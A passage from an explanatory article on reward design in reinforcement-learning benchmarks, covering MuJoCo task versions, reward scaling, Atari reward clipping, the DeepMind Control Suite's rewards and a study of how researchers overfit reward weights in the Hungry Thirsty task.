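Earlier versions also wrongly gave the survival bonus on steps when the robot was "unhealthy", meaning outside its permitted range of heights or angles. By default an episode ends at the first unhealthy step, so the error added one bonus per episode, 1 point for the Ant and 5 for the Humanoid. Farama Foundation says in its announcement that the correction speeds up learning, but gives no figure. The effect is probably small for an agent that already stays up. With a discount factor of 0.99, the Ant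 used to lose up to 99 points of future bonuses by falling and now loses up to 100. Early in training, when a robot may fall after 20 steps whatever it does, one bonus is a larger share of its total reward.

The announcement reports 5 to 7 per cent faster training for the Ant and Humanoid. That gain came from deleting observations that were always zero, so it doesn't measure the effect of any reward correction.

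Version 5 also corrected the logs, which list each reward term separately as well as the total. The entry for the Ant's control cost sometimes held the contact cost instead. This didn't affect agents trained on the total reward, but it could have badly misled a researcher who used the logs to measure how much the control cost contributed. With every joint at maximum torque, the Ant's control cost is about 100 times the largest possible contact cost. In some tasks, the logged control cost also wasn't multiplied by its weight.

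### Which scores can be compared

The developers' guidance on comparing versions depends on the robot. According to Gym's release notes, version 4 should have the same training curves as version 3, apart from the Ant's contact option. De Lazcano added that the Ant's reward in version 4 matches versions 2 and 3 if the contact forces are on. For the Humanoid, the Farama Foundation warns that scores from before and after Gym 0.21 are not comparable, because the robot's body changed in that release. The task names stayed the same, contrary to the convention that Towers and colleagues describe.

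In November 2019, a user called DanielTakeshi asked in the original GitHub thread about the contact bug whether papers that had used MuJoCo 2.0 could still be "trusted, reliable, or interesting". Another user, tarod13, replied that comparing those papers' scores with scores from older simulators was pointless, but that comparisons between methods on the same setup were as valid as any others.

DanielTakeshi then described a case that this reply doesn't cover. One paper finds that algorithm X is best with the old simulator, and a later paper finds that Y beats X with the new one. X might still beat Y with the old simulator, so the second paper may be less of an advance on the first than it seems, even though both are correct. The reply also assumes that the later researchers ran X again. If they copied its score from the earlier paper, they compared scores from two different tasks.

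You can't tell which simulator a paper used from the task name alone, since Ant-v2 and Ant-v3 ran on both. In another thread, *[Question] Observation in Humanoid/Ant-v2*, a user who tested one combination of versions got the same rewards as with the older simulator, but still advised anyone who needed certainty to install the exact versions used in the paper they were comparing against. That became harder in June 2025, when the Farama Foundation moved versions 2 and 3 of the tasks out of Gymnasium into a separate package because the old MuJoCo interface no longer had a maintainer and was blocking support for newer Python versions.

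### A survival bonus that hinders some algorithms

Even when everyone uses the same reward, its constants can suit one algorithm better than another. Schulman and colleagues added the survival bonus to stop agents from ending episodes early. Horia Mania, Aurelia Guy and Benjamin Recht found in *Simple Random Search Provides a Competitive Approach to Reinforcement Learning* (2018) that the same bonus trapped their own agents.

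Their method makes small random changes to all the numbers in a simple policy, runs whole episodes with the changed versions, and moves the policy towards the changes that scored better. With the bonus in place, it tended to find policies that made the robot stand still for 1,000 steps. A Humanoid that stands still earns about 5,000 points, while one that walks at 1 metre per second and falls after 500 steps earns about 3,125, before penalties. A search that compares whole episodes will therefore reject many first attempts at walking.

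Mania and colleagues subtracted the bonus during training and added it back when reporting scores, so that readers could compare their results with other people's. This is a reasonable way to test what random search can do, but the scores depend on both the algorithm and the altered reward. Other algorithms that were trained on the standard reward might also have scored higher with an altered one.

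The survival bonus also makes it important how an algorithm treats the end of an episode. Towers and colleagues distinguish termination, when the robot falls or finishes, from truncation, when time runs out. An Ant that has fallen will earn nothing more, but one still running at step 1,000 could have kept collecting survival bonuses. An algorithm that treats the time limit as a fall therefore records a value of zero for a healthy robot. The original Gym made this mistake easy because it did not clearly separate the two cases.

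The control cost can also depend on how an algorithm produces its actions. *CRAX (2026)*, a benchmark for training agents under safety limits, compares its own Ant with the one in an older benchmark, Safety-Gymnasium. Some algorithms squash every action into the range from −1 to 1. Others draw actions from a bell curve, and these can far exceed what a joint can deliver. MuJoCo then limits the command to the motor, but the control cost is calculated from the original action. If each joint's action has an average of zero and a standard deviation of 1, the expected control cost is 4 points a step, three times that of actions spread evenly between −1 and 1. An algorithm that draws from a bell curve can therefore start with a much larger penalty, unless its software clips the actions before the reward is calculated.

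### Reward scale as a hidden setting

Multiplying every reward by the same positive number leaves the best policy unchanged in theory, but it can affect whether an algorithm finds that policy. DDPG (deep deterministic policy gradient) trains one neural network to choose actions and another to predict the return. Duan and colleagues found it more sensitive than other methods to the size of the rewards and multiplied the rewards in all their tasks by 0.1, which seemed to make learning more stable. The network that predicts the return learns from squared errors, which shrink a hundredfold when rewards shrink tenfold, so its updates change.

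Later researchers adopted the reward scale of 0.1. Peter Henderson, Riashat Islam and colleagues (2018) tested the effect of scaling rewards in *Deep Reinforcement Learning That Matters*, a study of why results in the field are hard to reproduce. They trained DDPG with several reward scales and found that the choice could have a large effect. A scale that helped on one robot could hurt on another, and the effect also depended on whether the network normalised its internal signals. A researcher who tunes the scale for a new algorithm but leaves a rival at its default could therefore produce a performance difference that has little to do with the algorithms.

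Henderson and colleagues also showed how easily chance produces such differences. They ran one algorithm ten times on Half-Cheetah, changing only the random seed, and split the runs into two groups of five. The average learning curves of the two groups looked like those of two different algorithms. A small difference between two reward scales, or two versions of a task, is therefore weak evidence of a real effect if it comes from only a few runs.

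In soft actor-critic, an algorithm from the same year, the reward scale does change which policy is best. The algorithm rewards an agent for keeping its actions varied as well as for doing the task. It maximises the expected sum of

r + α·H

where r is the task reward, H is the entropy of the policy (a measure of how random its actions are) and α, the temperature, is the weight on that randomness. Multiplying r by 5 with α fixed at 1 gives the same ranking of policies as leaving r alone and setting α to 1/5. The reward scale is therefore an exchange rate between task reward and randomness.

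In the first paper on the method, *Soft Actor-Critic* (2018), Tuomas Haarnoja, Aurick Zhou and colleagues set this reward scale by hand for each task. They used 5 for Gym's Hopper, Walker, Half-Cheetah and Ant, 20 for Gym's Humanoid and 10 for rllab's Humanoid. One unit of entropy was therefore worth 0.2 points of task reward in Ant and 0.05 in Gym's Humanoid. They reported these values and described the scale as the only setting that needed tuning in practice.

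Later in 2018 the group published *Soft Actor-Critic Algorithms and Applications*, which replaced the hand-set scale with an automatic adjustment. The user chooses a target average entropy, and the algorithm raises α when the policy becomes too predictable and lowers it when the policy is too random. The default target is minus the number of action dimensions, so −8 for the Ant. A person still chose that rule, but it doesn't have to be retuned when somebody multiplies the reward by ten.

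Automatic scaling can also introduce bugs. Until a fix in April 2026, Gymnasium's tool for rescaling rewards during training behaved differently when a user ran many copies of a task at once than when they ran one.

### What recent papers report

Some recent papers give enough detail for a reader to reconstruct the reward. *Population-Free Pareto Tracking for Sample-Efficient Multi-Policy MORL (2025)*, on agents with several objectives, specifies MuJoCo 3.3.0, Gymnasium 1.1.1 and version 5 of the tasks, and includes its altered reward formulas. Its Ant has a control weight of 1 and a speed weight of 0.35, lowered to make the task harder. Applying half the maximum torque at every joint therefore incurs a penalty equal to the reward for moving at 5.7 metres per second, compared with 1 metre per second in the standard Ant-v5. In its Hopper, the control penalty is ten times smaller relative to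 the speed reward than in the standard task. Readers could not have learned of either change from the names "Ant-v5" and "Hopper-v5" alone.

*Training Hybrid Quantum Policies with Classical Surrogates for Actor-Critic Reinforcement Learning (2025)* uses version 4 for two robots and version 5 for two others. It cites the changes to the Humanoid's reward and compares scores only within the same version. *Momba (2026)* still uses version 4 throughout, but with episodes of 500 steps, half the default, so its totals are not comparable even with standard version 4 scores. Both papers are examples of careful reporting, but they don't show how common it is.

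*Outperforming 1000 Euclidean Layers With Hyperbolic Goal-Conditioned RL (2026)* traces a mismatch in Humanoid results to Brax, another physics simulator. The task's code set a shorter time step, but Brax up to version 0.10.3 used the old value from a second copy of that setting, so the difference wasn't visible in the task's code. Each action lasted 0.03 seconds in those versions and 0.015 seconds from version 0.10.4 on. Because discounting works per step, an agent with the same discount factor looked half as many seconds ahead after the upgrade.

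One response is to record these details automatically. *Minari (2026)* describes a library of recorded behaviour that agents can learn from without acting themselves. The library stores the task's specification with each dataset, including any added code that changed the task. The dataset's creator can also list the required software versions, which the library checks against the user's installation when it rebuilds the task.

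## Atari and the DeepMind Control Suite: attempts to standardise reward

The Ant and the Hopper have very different reward weights, probably because each robot's reward was set separately. Two other benchmarks were meant to avoid per-task weights. In the Atari benchmark, the reward is the score designed by each game's makers, and researchers at the AI company DeepMind applied one rule to every game to put the scores on a common scale. DeepMind's Control Suite, a set of simulated robot tasks, builds its rewards from a single function whose value always lies between 0 and 1.

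### Clipping the score

The Arcade Learning Environment lets a program play games from the Atari 2600, a popular console of the 1980s, in an emulator. The reward at each step is the change in the score. In *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2013), Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues trained neural networks to play seven of the games from the screen images. Their method, the deep Q-network (DQN), predicts the discounted return from each available action and picks the action with the highest prediction.

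Mnih and colleagues wanted the same settings to work in every game, which was hard because scores vary so much between games. The highest possible scores range from 10 in Surround to 89 million in Video Pinball, according to *Reward Scale Robustness for Proximal Policy Optimization via DreamerV3 Tricks* (2023). Larger rewards produce larger updates to the network, so a learning rate that suits one game can be useless in another. During training, they therefore replaced every positive reward with 1 and every negative reward with −1, but they still judged the trained agents by the real scores. Later papers describe the rule as clipping rewards to the range from −1 to 1, which has the same effect when scores are whole numbers.

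Mnih and colleagues acknowledged that clipping left the agent unable to tell a large reward from a small one. In effect, clipping gives each event in a game a new weight. In Ms. Pac-Man, a pellet is worth 25 points and a ghost up to 1,600, according to *Learning values across many orders of magnitude* (van Hasselt, Guez and colleagues, 2016). The most valuable ghost is therefore worth 64 pellets in the game's score but only one after clipping.

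Clipping rewards can reverse which of two strategies is better. Suppose one player spends a minute eating 40 pellets, for 1,000 points, and another eats 10 pellets and two 800-point ghosts, for 1,850. The second player has the higher score, but an agent trained on clipped rewards would receive 40 for the first strategy and 12 for the second, because a ghost and a pellet each count as 1.

DQN's successors mostly kept its reward clipping. Even *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences*, which is about learning rewards from people's choices, describes Atari agents whose rewards are clipped to the same range and whose episodes end whenever they lose a life. Most researchers ended episodes this way, according to Pohlen, Piot and colleagues (2018) in *Observe and Look Further*, and it makes agents averse to risk, because any action that loses a life has no future value. The games' makers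 set no such penalty in the score, and a player who loses a life but has others left can go on collecting points.

Clipping still worked well. *Return-based Scaling* (2021) attributes this to the design of many Atari games, in which collecting as many rewards as possible, whatever their size, is a good way to play. Clipping therefore builds in some knowledge about Atari, and might do badly in a domain where one rare event matters more than a thousand common ones.

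### Training on the real score

Van Hasselt and colleagues replaced clipping with Pop-Art, which normalises the targets the network learns from (estimates of the return in points). Pop-Art keeps a running average μ and standard deviation σ of these targets and trains the network on (target − μ)/σ. Whenever μ and σ change, it adjusts the network's last layer so that the predictions in points stay the same. Normalising doesn't change which action has the highest prediction, so a ghost is still worth up to 64 pellets.

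"Learning Values Across Many Orders of Magnitude" compares two versions of an improved DQN, one trained with reward clipping and the other with Pop-Art, on 57 games for 200 million frames each. Pop-Art did at least as well on 32 games and worse on 25. The median difference was only 0.4 per cent in Pop-Art's favour, but scores on individual games changed a great deal. In Ms. Pac-Man, the Pop-Art agent learned to hunt ghosts and scored higher. Scores also rose sharply in Gopher and Centipede, and fell substantially in Video Pinball and Star Gunner.

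In Time Pilot, one of the failures, the Pop-Art agent learned to shoot a mothership quickly, which brings many points and leads to the next level. The clipped agent ignored the mothership and shot at anything that moved, but finished with more points. Van Hasselt and colleagues attribute this partly to the discount factor of 0.99, which made both agents look only a dozen or so seconds ahead. If so, an agent that cannot plan far ahead can score higher when trained on the distorted reward than on the true one.

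*Multi-task Deep Reinforcement Learning with PopArt* (2018) reports that a single agent trained with Pop-Art on all 57 games reached a median of 110 per cent of human performance when rewards were clipped and 101 per cent when they were not. Without Pop-Art, the same kind of agent barely reached 60 per cent on clipped rewards and stayed near zero on unclipped ones, so clipping had helped a great deal to keep learning stable.

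Pohlen and colleagues took a different approach and compressed the predicted returns with the function

h(z) = sign(z)·(√(|z| + 1) − 1) + 0.01z

which turns 100 into about 10 and 10,000 into about 199. To update a prediction, the algorithm converts the prediction for the next state back into points, discounts it, adds the new reward in points, and compresses the total. The order of these steps is important. In the Ms. Pac-Man example, compressing the two totals gives 40.6 for the pellets and 60.5 for the ghosts, so the ranking survives. If the algorithm compressed each reward separately and then added them up, the pellets would win by about 174 to 114.

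The proof that this leaves the best policy unchanged covers only games without chance events. Suppose an agent can take a certain 400 points or a 50 per cent chance of 1,000, and the game then ends. The gamble is worth more on average, at 500 points. But h(400) is about 23.0 and half of h(1,000) is about 20.3, so an agent maximising the compressed values would take the certain 400. In games with chance events, the function can therefore introduce an attitude to risk that is not in the game's score. This may matter little for Atari, because *The Formalism-Implementation Gap in Reinforcement Learning Research* (2025) describes the console as deterministic by design.

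Pohlen and colleagues' agent beat an average human on 40 of 42 games with the same settings for every game. It's hard to attribute this to the unclipped rewards, since the agent also learned from an expert's recorded games and used a discount factor of 0.999. In Bowling, where clipping makes one pin count as much as ten, it scored 211. Rainbow, an earlier DQN variant trained on clipped rewards, scored 30, which is below the random-play score of 35. When Pohlen and colleagues removed the compression on six games, or replaced it with Pop-Art, performance was significantly worse, but they don't report a version with clipped rewards. Compression later became the usual choice for unclipped Atari rewards, according to *Adapting to Reward Progressivity via Spectral Reinforcement Learning* (2021), which lists Agent57 among the systems that used it.

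### Weights between games

A researcher who has scores from 57 games still needs a way to combine them. The usual answer is the human-normalised score:

100 × (agent − random) / (human − random)

Human-normalised scores set random play at 0 and the human tester at 100. This also weights the games, because each game's points are divided by the gap between the tester's score and the random score. In the scores that Pohlen and colleagues list, the gap is 28.4 points in Breakout and 4,728 in Montezuma's Revenge, which has long stretches between rewards. One point in Breakout therefore counts as much as about 166 points in Montezuma's Revenge.

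The weights depend on how well the testers played. In Asteroids, the average human in the same list scored 47,389 points and the expert who recorded the demonstrations scored 18,100. An agent with 20,000 points would get 41 per cent measured against the average human and 111 per cent measured against the expert. In Double Dunk, the printed scores for random play and the average human are both −16.0, so the formula would divide by zero.

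How researchers summarise the normalised scores also affects which agent looks better. In Pohlen and colleagues' comparison, an agent called Ape-X DQN had a mean score of 1,770 per cent and a median of 421 per cent. Their own agent, with a network of the standard size, had a lower mean (1,536 per cent) and median (339 per cent), but it matched or beat the average human on 39 games, compared with 31 for Ape-X DQN. Which agent is better depends on whether a very high score in Breakout should make up for failing at Montezuma's Revenge, as it can in the mean but not in a count of games at or above human level.

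### Rewards between 0 and 1

The Control Suite's designers wrote their rewards from scratch, so they could fix the scale in advance. An episode normally lasts 1,000 steps and each step earns at most 1, so the highest possible return is 1,000 in every benchmark task. As with Gym's Half-Cheetah, episodes don't end when a robot falls, so no survival bonus is needed.

Most of the rewards use a function called tolerance, which measures how close a quantity is to an acceptable range. It has three main settings:

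- The bounds are the ends of the acceptable range. Inside them the function is 1.
- The margin, m, is a distance outside the bounds over which the function falls. With a margin of 0 it drops straight to 0.
- The value at the margin, v, is what the function returns at exactly that distance.

The designer also chooses how the reward falls as a quantity moves outside the bounds. In the linear version, the reward at distance d outside the bounds is 1 − (1 − v)·d/m, or 0 if that is negative, where v is the reward at distance m. The default is a bell curve with v = 0.1.

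For the Hopper's hopping task, the Suite multiplies two of these terms. The first is 1 if the torso is between 0.6 and 2 metres above the foot and 0 otherwise. The second is 1 at speeds of 2 metres per second or more. Below that bound it falls linearly, reaching 0.5 at the margin, which is 1 metre per second lower. A Hopper moving at 1.2 metres per second is 0.8 below the bound, so its speed term is 1 − 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.6. Its reward for the step is then 0.6 if it is standing tall enough and 0 if its body has sunk too low.

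The next table shows how five invented behaviours score over 1,000 steps under this reward and two alternatives that also stay between 0 and 1. One doubles the target speed and the margin. The other averages the two terms instead of multiplying them.

| Behaviour | Suite's reward | Target of 4 m/s | Average of the terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standing still | 0 | 0 | 500 |
| 1.2 m/s, always tall enough | 600 | 300 | 800 |
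| 3 m/s, too low half the time | 500 | 375 | 750 |
| 2 m/s, always tall enough | 1,000 | 500 | 1,000 |
| 4 m/s, always tall enough | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |

With the Suite's target speed, the slow, steady Hopper scores higher than the fast one that keeps sinking, but a target of 4 metres per second reverses the order. The Suite's reward also stops increasing once a Hopper reaches the target speed, so going from 2 to 4 metres per second adds no reward.

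Multiplying the reward terms rather than averaging them matters most at the start of training. A Hopper that only stands would get half the maximum reward from an average, but it gets nothing from a product until it stands and moves forward at the same time. A product also sets no fixed trade-off between its terms, because the value of extra speed depends on whether the robot is standing. But it does not strictly forbid sinking, because rewards add up across steps and the robot can make up later for a step that earned 0.

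The margin determines how much partial reward an unskilled agent receives. Cutting it from 1 to 0.5 would leave the Hopper's target speed unchanged but remove all reward below 1 metre per second.

The Suite also still uses ordinary weights. In the Walker's posture term, height has three times the weight of an upright torso, and the designers multiply this term by (5 × speed term + 1)/6. A Walker that stands still therefore earns about 167 points in an episode, while a Hopper would earn none. The walking and running tasks use the same body and formula but have target speeds of 1 and 8 metres per second, so a steady 1 metre per second earns the full 1,000 points for walking and about 271 for running.

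Others have since changed the Suite's rewards. MotrixLab's *Single-Leg Hopping Robot*, which re-creates the Suite's Hopper in another simulator, keeps the target speed of 2 but adds reward terms for the knee and for contact.

### Two Hoppers, two rankings

Gym's Hopper and the Suite's Hopper look alike and have the same stated goal, so an algorithm that is good at one ought to be good at the other. Voelcker, Hussing and Eaton (2024), in *Can we hop in general?*, tested this with four algorithms whose authors had all originally used Gym's version:

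- Soft actor-critic learns directly from experience.
- MBPO (model-based policy optimization) also learns to predict how the robot moves, and trains partly on its own predictions.
- ALM (aligned latent models) learns a compressed model of the robot together with the policy.
- DIAYN (Diversity Is All You Need) receives no reward and learns a collection of skills that a second network can tell apart.

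The two tasks differ in three ways. The Suite's robot has an extra joint in its torso. The Suite's reward is the product described above, while Gym adds a survival bonus to a reward for speed and subtracts a small penalty for effort. Gym also ends the episode when the robot topples, while the Suite continues until step 1,000, giving a reward of 0 while the robot lies there. To isolate the last difference, Voelcker and colleagues added a third version, Gym's Hopper without the early ending. They ran 30 random seeds and kept each algorithm's settings the same on all versions.

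On Gym's Hopper, MBPO and ALM, which both learn a model, did as well as soft actor-critic or better. On the Suite's Hopper, soft actor-critic struggled and the other two earned no reward, even after moderate tuning. A researcher who used only one of these tasks would have concluded that learning a model helps if the task was Gym's, and the opposite if it was the Suite's. The second conclusion would also have been too broad, because TD-MPC2, a newer algorithm that learns a model, does well on the Suite's Hopper.

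Early ending explains only part of the gap. Without it, soft actor-critic and ALM had similar returns on Gym's robot, and only MBPO struggled. The rest of the gap could come from the reward, the extra joint or the differences in what the agent observes, and the experiment can't separate these. The reward is a plausible cause, since a Gym Hopper that learns only to stand earns 1 point a step, while a Suite Hopper that does so earns nothing. Using the Suite's reward on Gym's robot would be the natural next test.

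In the original work on Gym's Hopper, DIAYN learned a variety of moving skills. On the Suite's version, Voelcker and colleagues found that almost all the skills they displayed consisted of moving into a pose within the first 50 to 100 steps and holding it. Poses are easy to tell apart, and because the Suite doesn't end episodes early, a robot can hold one while lying on the ground. DIAYN ignores the reward, so reward weights can't explain the difference. Gym's rule for ending episodes had helped produce the moving skills.

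### The case for an arbitrary standard

A shared reward lets researchers compare new algorithms with old ones and stops them from choosing weights that favour their own new algorithms, so these results don't show that they should write their own rewards. Few people need a program that plays Breakout or a simulated leg that hops. Voelcker and colleagues describe such tasks as stand-ins for problems that are harder to specify. On this view, it doesn't much matter whether a ghost should be worth 64 pellets or one, as long as everyone uses the same figure.

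That defence works if algorithms would rank similarly under another, equally arbitrary standard. Voelcker and colleagues point to ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs used to test image recognition, where methods kept their ranking when other researchers built a new test set. The ranking on the Hopper changed between suites. One robot and four algorithms are a small sample, and all four had been developed on Gym's version, which may have exaggerated the gap. Even so, the result is a reason not to treat a win on one suite as evidence about walking robots in general.

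A shared standard is also useful only if researchers know what it contains. *On Inductive Biases in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019) observes that many agents train on one objective and are scored on another. Voelcker and colleagues want authors to explain why they chose a benchmark and how its features affect their algorithm. They suggest describing tasks by measurable quantities, such as how hard it is to find the first reward, rather than by labels like "legged robot".

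## Hungry Thirsty and Lunar Lander: experiments on experts who choose reward weights

Source code and version histories show which reward weights a benchmark's designers chose, but rarely how they chose them. In *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023) studied how people make these choices. They surveyed reward designers, trained agents with thousands of different rewards for one small task, and then gave 30 people with reinforcement learning experience an hour to find a good reward for that task.

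The survey covered 24 practitioners from two large companies and two US universities, all of whom had designed a reward function in the past year. Twenty-two had refined their latest reward by trial and error, as designers of driving rewards do. Fifteen had started from someone else's reward function, which is how the Ant's weights seem to have spread. To judge a reward, 18 watched how the trained agent behaved and 15 plotted a measure of performance. Only two scored example behaviours with the reward function, which can expose a bad trade-off before any training.

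Thirteen of the 24 experts had changed the reward because the agent had stopped improving, and seven because it had found a loophole. Both kinds of change edit the same few numbers, although the first helps the algorithm learn and the second corrects the goal.

### A grid with food and water

Satinder Singh, Richard Lewis and Andrew Barto introduced the Hungry Thirsty task in 2009. An agent spends 200 steps on a small grid. Food is in one corner and water in another, and walls block some of the paths between them. On each step the agent can move in one of four directions, eat or drink.

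Eating works only at the food and only if the agent is not thirsty. It relieves hunger for a single step, so the agent has to keep eating. Drinking works only at the water. An agent that is not thirsty has a 10 per cent chance of becoming thirsty on each step. The agent therefore has to drink, walk to the food, eat until it gets thirsty, and walk back to the water.

The task metric is the number of steps on which the agent is not hungry. The reward consists of four numbers, one for each combination of hunger and thirst:

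| | Thirsty | Not thirsty |
|---|---|---|
| Hungry | a | b |
| Not hungry | c | d |

Booth and colleagues write a reward as [a, b, c, d]. The reward [0, 0, 1, 1] is the task metric itself. Learning algorithms can often solve the task with it, but many learn faster if the reward also includes a hint, such as a bonus for not being thirsty. For a version of the task that never ends, the best reward Singh and colleagues found was [−0.05, −0.01, 1.0, 0.5].

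Because every episode lasts 200 steps, adding the same amount to all four numbers, or multiplying them all by the same positive number, does not change the best behaviour. The four numbers therefore amount to only two choices about trade-offs, fewer than almost any reward people use in practice.

### A definition of reward overfitting

To define reward overfitting precisely, Booth and colleagues use the term "learning context" for an algorithm, its settings and a task without its reward. Let J(r, D) be the average value of the task metric for agents trained with reward r in a set of contexts D. A reward r1 is overfit to a narrow set of contexts D1, drawn from a wider set D, if there is another reward r2 for which

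J(r1, D1) > J(r2, D1) and J(r1, D) < J(r2, D)

This means that r1 does better than r2 in the contexts where somebody tried it, but worse across the whole range. The definition is based on overfitting in ordinary machine learning, where a model is overfit if it does well on its training examples and badly on new ones. Here the reward replaces the model, and the algorithms and settings replace the examples.

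Whether a reward is overfit depends on what D contains. An engineer who will only train one robot with one algorithm has little reason to care how the reward works with other algorithms. For a benchmark, D includes every algorithm anyone might want to compare, so an overfit reward can bias the comparison. It can also mislead researchers who remove one component of an algorithm to see whether it helped. If they tuned the reward with the component in place, performance may drop without it only because the reward no longer suits the algorithm.

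### Thousands of rewards for one task

To measure how common overfitting is, Booth and colleagues let each of the four numbers be 0, ±0.05, ±0.1, ±0.5 or ±1. They dropped combinations that clearly rewarded the wrong behaviour, such as those with the highest reward for drinking, which left 5,196 reward functions. For each one they trained ten agents with Q-learning, a simple algorithm that keeps a table of estimated returns for every action in every state. They then repeated the training with different discount factors and different learning rates, which set how far each new experience moves an estimate.

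Each reward's score was the total number of steps without hunger during training, so it reflected both how quickly the agent learned and how good its final policy was. Booth and colleagues ranked the rewards by score in each context and compared the rankings using Kendall's tau, which is 1 if two rankings agree on every pair of rewards, −1 if they disagree on every pair, and about 0 if they are unrelated.

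They also compared four algorithms. PPO (proximal policy optimization) and A2C (advantage actor-critic) adjust a policy directly, and DDQN refines the deep Q-network that DeepMind used for Atari. Neural networks take much longer to train than a table, so the comparison used only 107 rewards, all written by participants in their later study and all correct in easy layouts of the grid.

| What differed between the two contexts | Rewards | Rank correlation |
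|---|---|---|
| Discount factor 0.99 or 0.8 | 5,196 | 0.07 |
| Discount factor 0.99 or 0.5 | 5,196 | 0.04 |
| Discount factor 0.8 or 0.5 | 5,196 | 0.12 |
| Learning rate 0.25 or 0.05 | 5,196 | 0.11 |
| PPO or A2C | 107 | 0.25 |
| PPO or Q-learning | 107 | 0.13 |
| PPO or DDQN | 107 | −0.04 |
| A2C or Q-learning | 107 | −0.08 |
| A2C or DDQN | 107 | −0.01 |
| DDQN or Q-learning | 107 | −0.06 |

A correlation of 0.07 means that, leaving out ties, a reward that beats another with a discount factor of 0.99 also beats it with 0.8 only about 54 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent by chance.

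These correlations are hard to interpret, partly because changing the discount factor can change which behaviour a reward favours, as it did for the parcel robot. A reward might therefore drop in the ranking because it now describes a different goal. Changing the learning rate has no such effect, yet the correlation across learning rates was almost as low. Chance also lowers the correlations. Each score is an average of only ten runs, and if many rewards have similar scores, their order depends on luck.

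Booth and colleagues retrained agents on selected rewards 1,000 more times, so the largest differences can't be due to luck. With the reward [−1, −1, −1, 0.1], agents averaged about 94,000 steps without hunger over a training run when the discount factor was 0.8, and about 13,000 when it was 0.99.

An even clearer case involves two rewards that describe the same goal, [−0.05, −0.05, 0.5, 0.5] and [−1, −1, 0.1, 0.1]. Each is the task metric multiplied by a positive number and shifted by a constant, so they rank all possible behaviours in the same order. With a discount factor of 0.5, the second was among the three best of the 5,196 rewards in the original search. With a discount factor of 0.99, the first averaged about 98,000 in the retraining and the second about 18,000.

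The reason is probably the size of the penalties. If the agent's estimates all start at zero, every action it tries soon looks worse than the ones it hasn't tried, so it keeps switching until all the estimates have fallen far enough. A penalty of 1 on every step adds up to about −2 with a discount factor of 0.5 but about −100 with 0.99, so the estimates have much further to fall at 0.99, regardless of how bad anyone thinks hunger is.

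In 16 of 18 retraining tests, the best reward for one setting significantly outperformed one of the top three for another. In the other two, [−0.05, −0.05, 0.5, 0.5], which ranked first with a discount factor of 0.99, did at least as well as the top-ranked rewards for discount factors of 0.5 and 0.8. For PPO and A2C, the best of the 107 rewards was the task metric itself, [0, 0, 1, 1]. A few rewards can therefore work in many contexts even when rank correlations across thousands of rewards are low, and in this task the rewards closest to the metric did well.

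The most extreme result came from [−0.1, 0.2, 0.5, 1], which scored 232,055 with DDQN and 107 with A2C. Over 5,000 episodes, that is about 46 steps without hunger per episode with DDQN and one such step every 47 episodes with A2C. When Booth and colleagues ran the same test 30 more times, the averages were about 139,000 and 15,000. They had picked this reward because its gap was the largest, so a smaller gap was to be expected, but DDQN still scored about nine times as high as A2C.

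### Thirty people and four numbers

To study how people choose rewards, Booth and colleagues recruited 30 participants from four US research universities: one postdoctoral researcher, 17 PhD students, five master's students and seven advanced undergraduates. All had done research with reinforcement learning or passed a course that covered it in depth. Some had less experience than the word "expert" suggests, but people like them write a good deal of the field's code.

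Each participant had an hour to choose a reward, an algorithm and its settings while thinking aloud. They could train as many agents as time allowed and see graphs of both the task metric and their own reward. They earned $40, plus $10 if their agent was among the ten best by the task metric. The first 12 participants worked on a 6 × 6 grid. Many struggled, so the researchers gave the other 18 a 4 × 4 grid.

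The food and water changed position each time a participant trained a new agent, and the reward was supposed to work in every layout. To test this independently of the participants' learning algorithms, Booth and colleagues calculated the best policy for each submitted reward and checked whether it kept the agent from being hungry for as many steps as the best policy for the task metric. Of the submitted rewards, 83 per cent passed when food and water were in neighbouring corners with a short path between them, but only 47 per cent passed when they were as far apart as possible.

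Almost all participants (97 per cent) added shaping to the reward, although every available algorithm could learn from the task metric alone. Participants tried an average of 4.1 different rewards. Half named a specific fault at least once before changing a number, but others admitted to guessing. P28 gave reasons for three of the four numbers and said of the last, "I'll just assign some arbitrary small value." P25 mentioned having heard that reward scaling was important.

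Of the 22 participants who tried several rewards and submitted one that was correct in easy layouts, 15 had overfitted by the study's measure. Booth and colleagues retrained agents on every reward these participants had tried, using DDQN, PPO and A2C with standard settings. They counted a submitted reward as overfit if, with any of the three algorithms, an earlier one beat it by at least 20,000 steps without hunger, an average of four per episode. P20, for example, had tried [−0.1, 0.1, −0.1, 1], which scored 138,092 with DDQN, but submitted [−5, 15, 5, 100], which scored 1,031. The two rewards have fairly similar proportions, but the submitted one is about a hundred times larger.

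This test is looser than the formal definition. It leaves out the algorithm and settings that the participant chose, so it can't confirm that the submitted reward worked better with them than the abandoned one. Participants who tried more rewards also had more chances to meet the test's criterion. The figure of 15 in 22 is good evidence that people often abandoned a reward that would have worked better with a standard algorithm, but weaker evidence that they did so because they had tuned the submitted reward to their own algorithm.

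### Why P25's agent keeps drinking

Most participants (83 per cent) chose the reward weights by rating how good it is to be in each state. Only 30 per cent mentioned how rewards add up over time or how often the agent would visit each state. Booth and colleagues consider this the main cause of the incorrect rewards.

P25 reasoned that it is best to be neither hungry nor thirsty, worst to be both, and better to relieve thirst than hunger, and so chose the weights [−1.0, 0.3, −0.35, 1.0]. These weights rate single moments sensibly, since a thirsty agent can't eat. But the agent maximises its total reward over many steps, and the best policy for doing that is to stay at the water and drink.

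The arithmetic is easy to check. Suppose the food is nine steps from the water, the longest distance on the small grid, and that an agent that drinks on every step never gets thirsty. It is always hungry, so it earns 0.3 a step. An agent that goes for food, and reaches it before getting thirsty, earns on average:

- 9 × 0.3 = 2.7 on the way to the food.
- 9 × 1.0 − 0.35 = 8.65 at the food. The 10 per cent chance of thirst gives it ten meals on average, the last of which leaves it thirsty.
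- 9 × (−1.0) = −9 on the way back, when it is both hungry and thirsty.
- 0.3 for the first drink.

The trip earns 2.65 in 29 steps, while drinking for the same 29 steps earns 8.7. The next table gives the same calculation for a shorter distance, another participant's reward and the task metric.

| Reward | Food 3 steps away: trip | Drinking instead | Food 9 steps away: trip | Drinking instead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
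| P25: [−1.0, 0.3, −0.35, 1.0] | 6.85 | 5.1 | 2.65 | 8.7 |
| P23: [−0.05, 0.5, 0.5, 1.0] | 11.35 | 8.5 | 14.05 | 14.5 |
| Task metric: [0, 0, 1, 1] | 10 | 0 | 10 | 0 |

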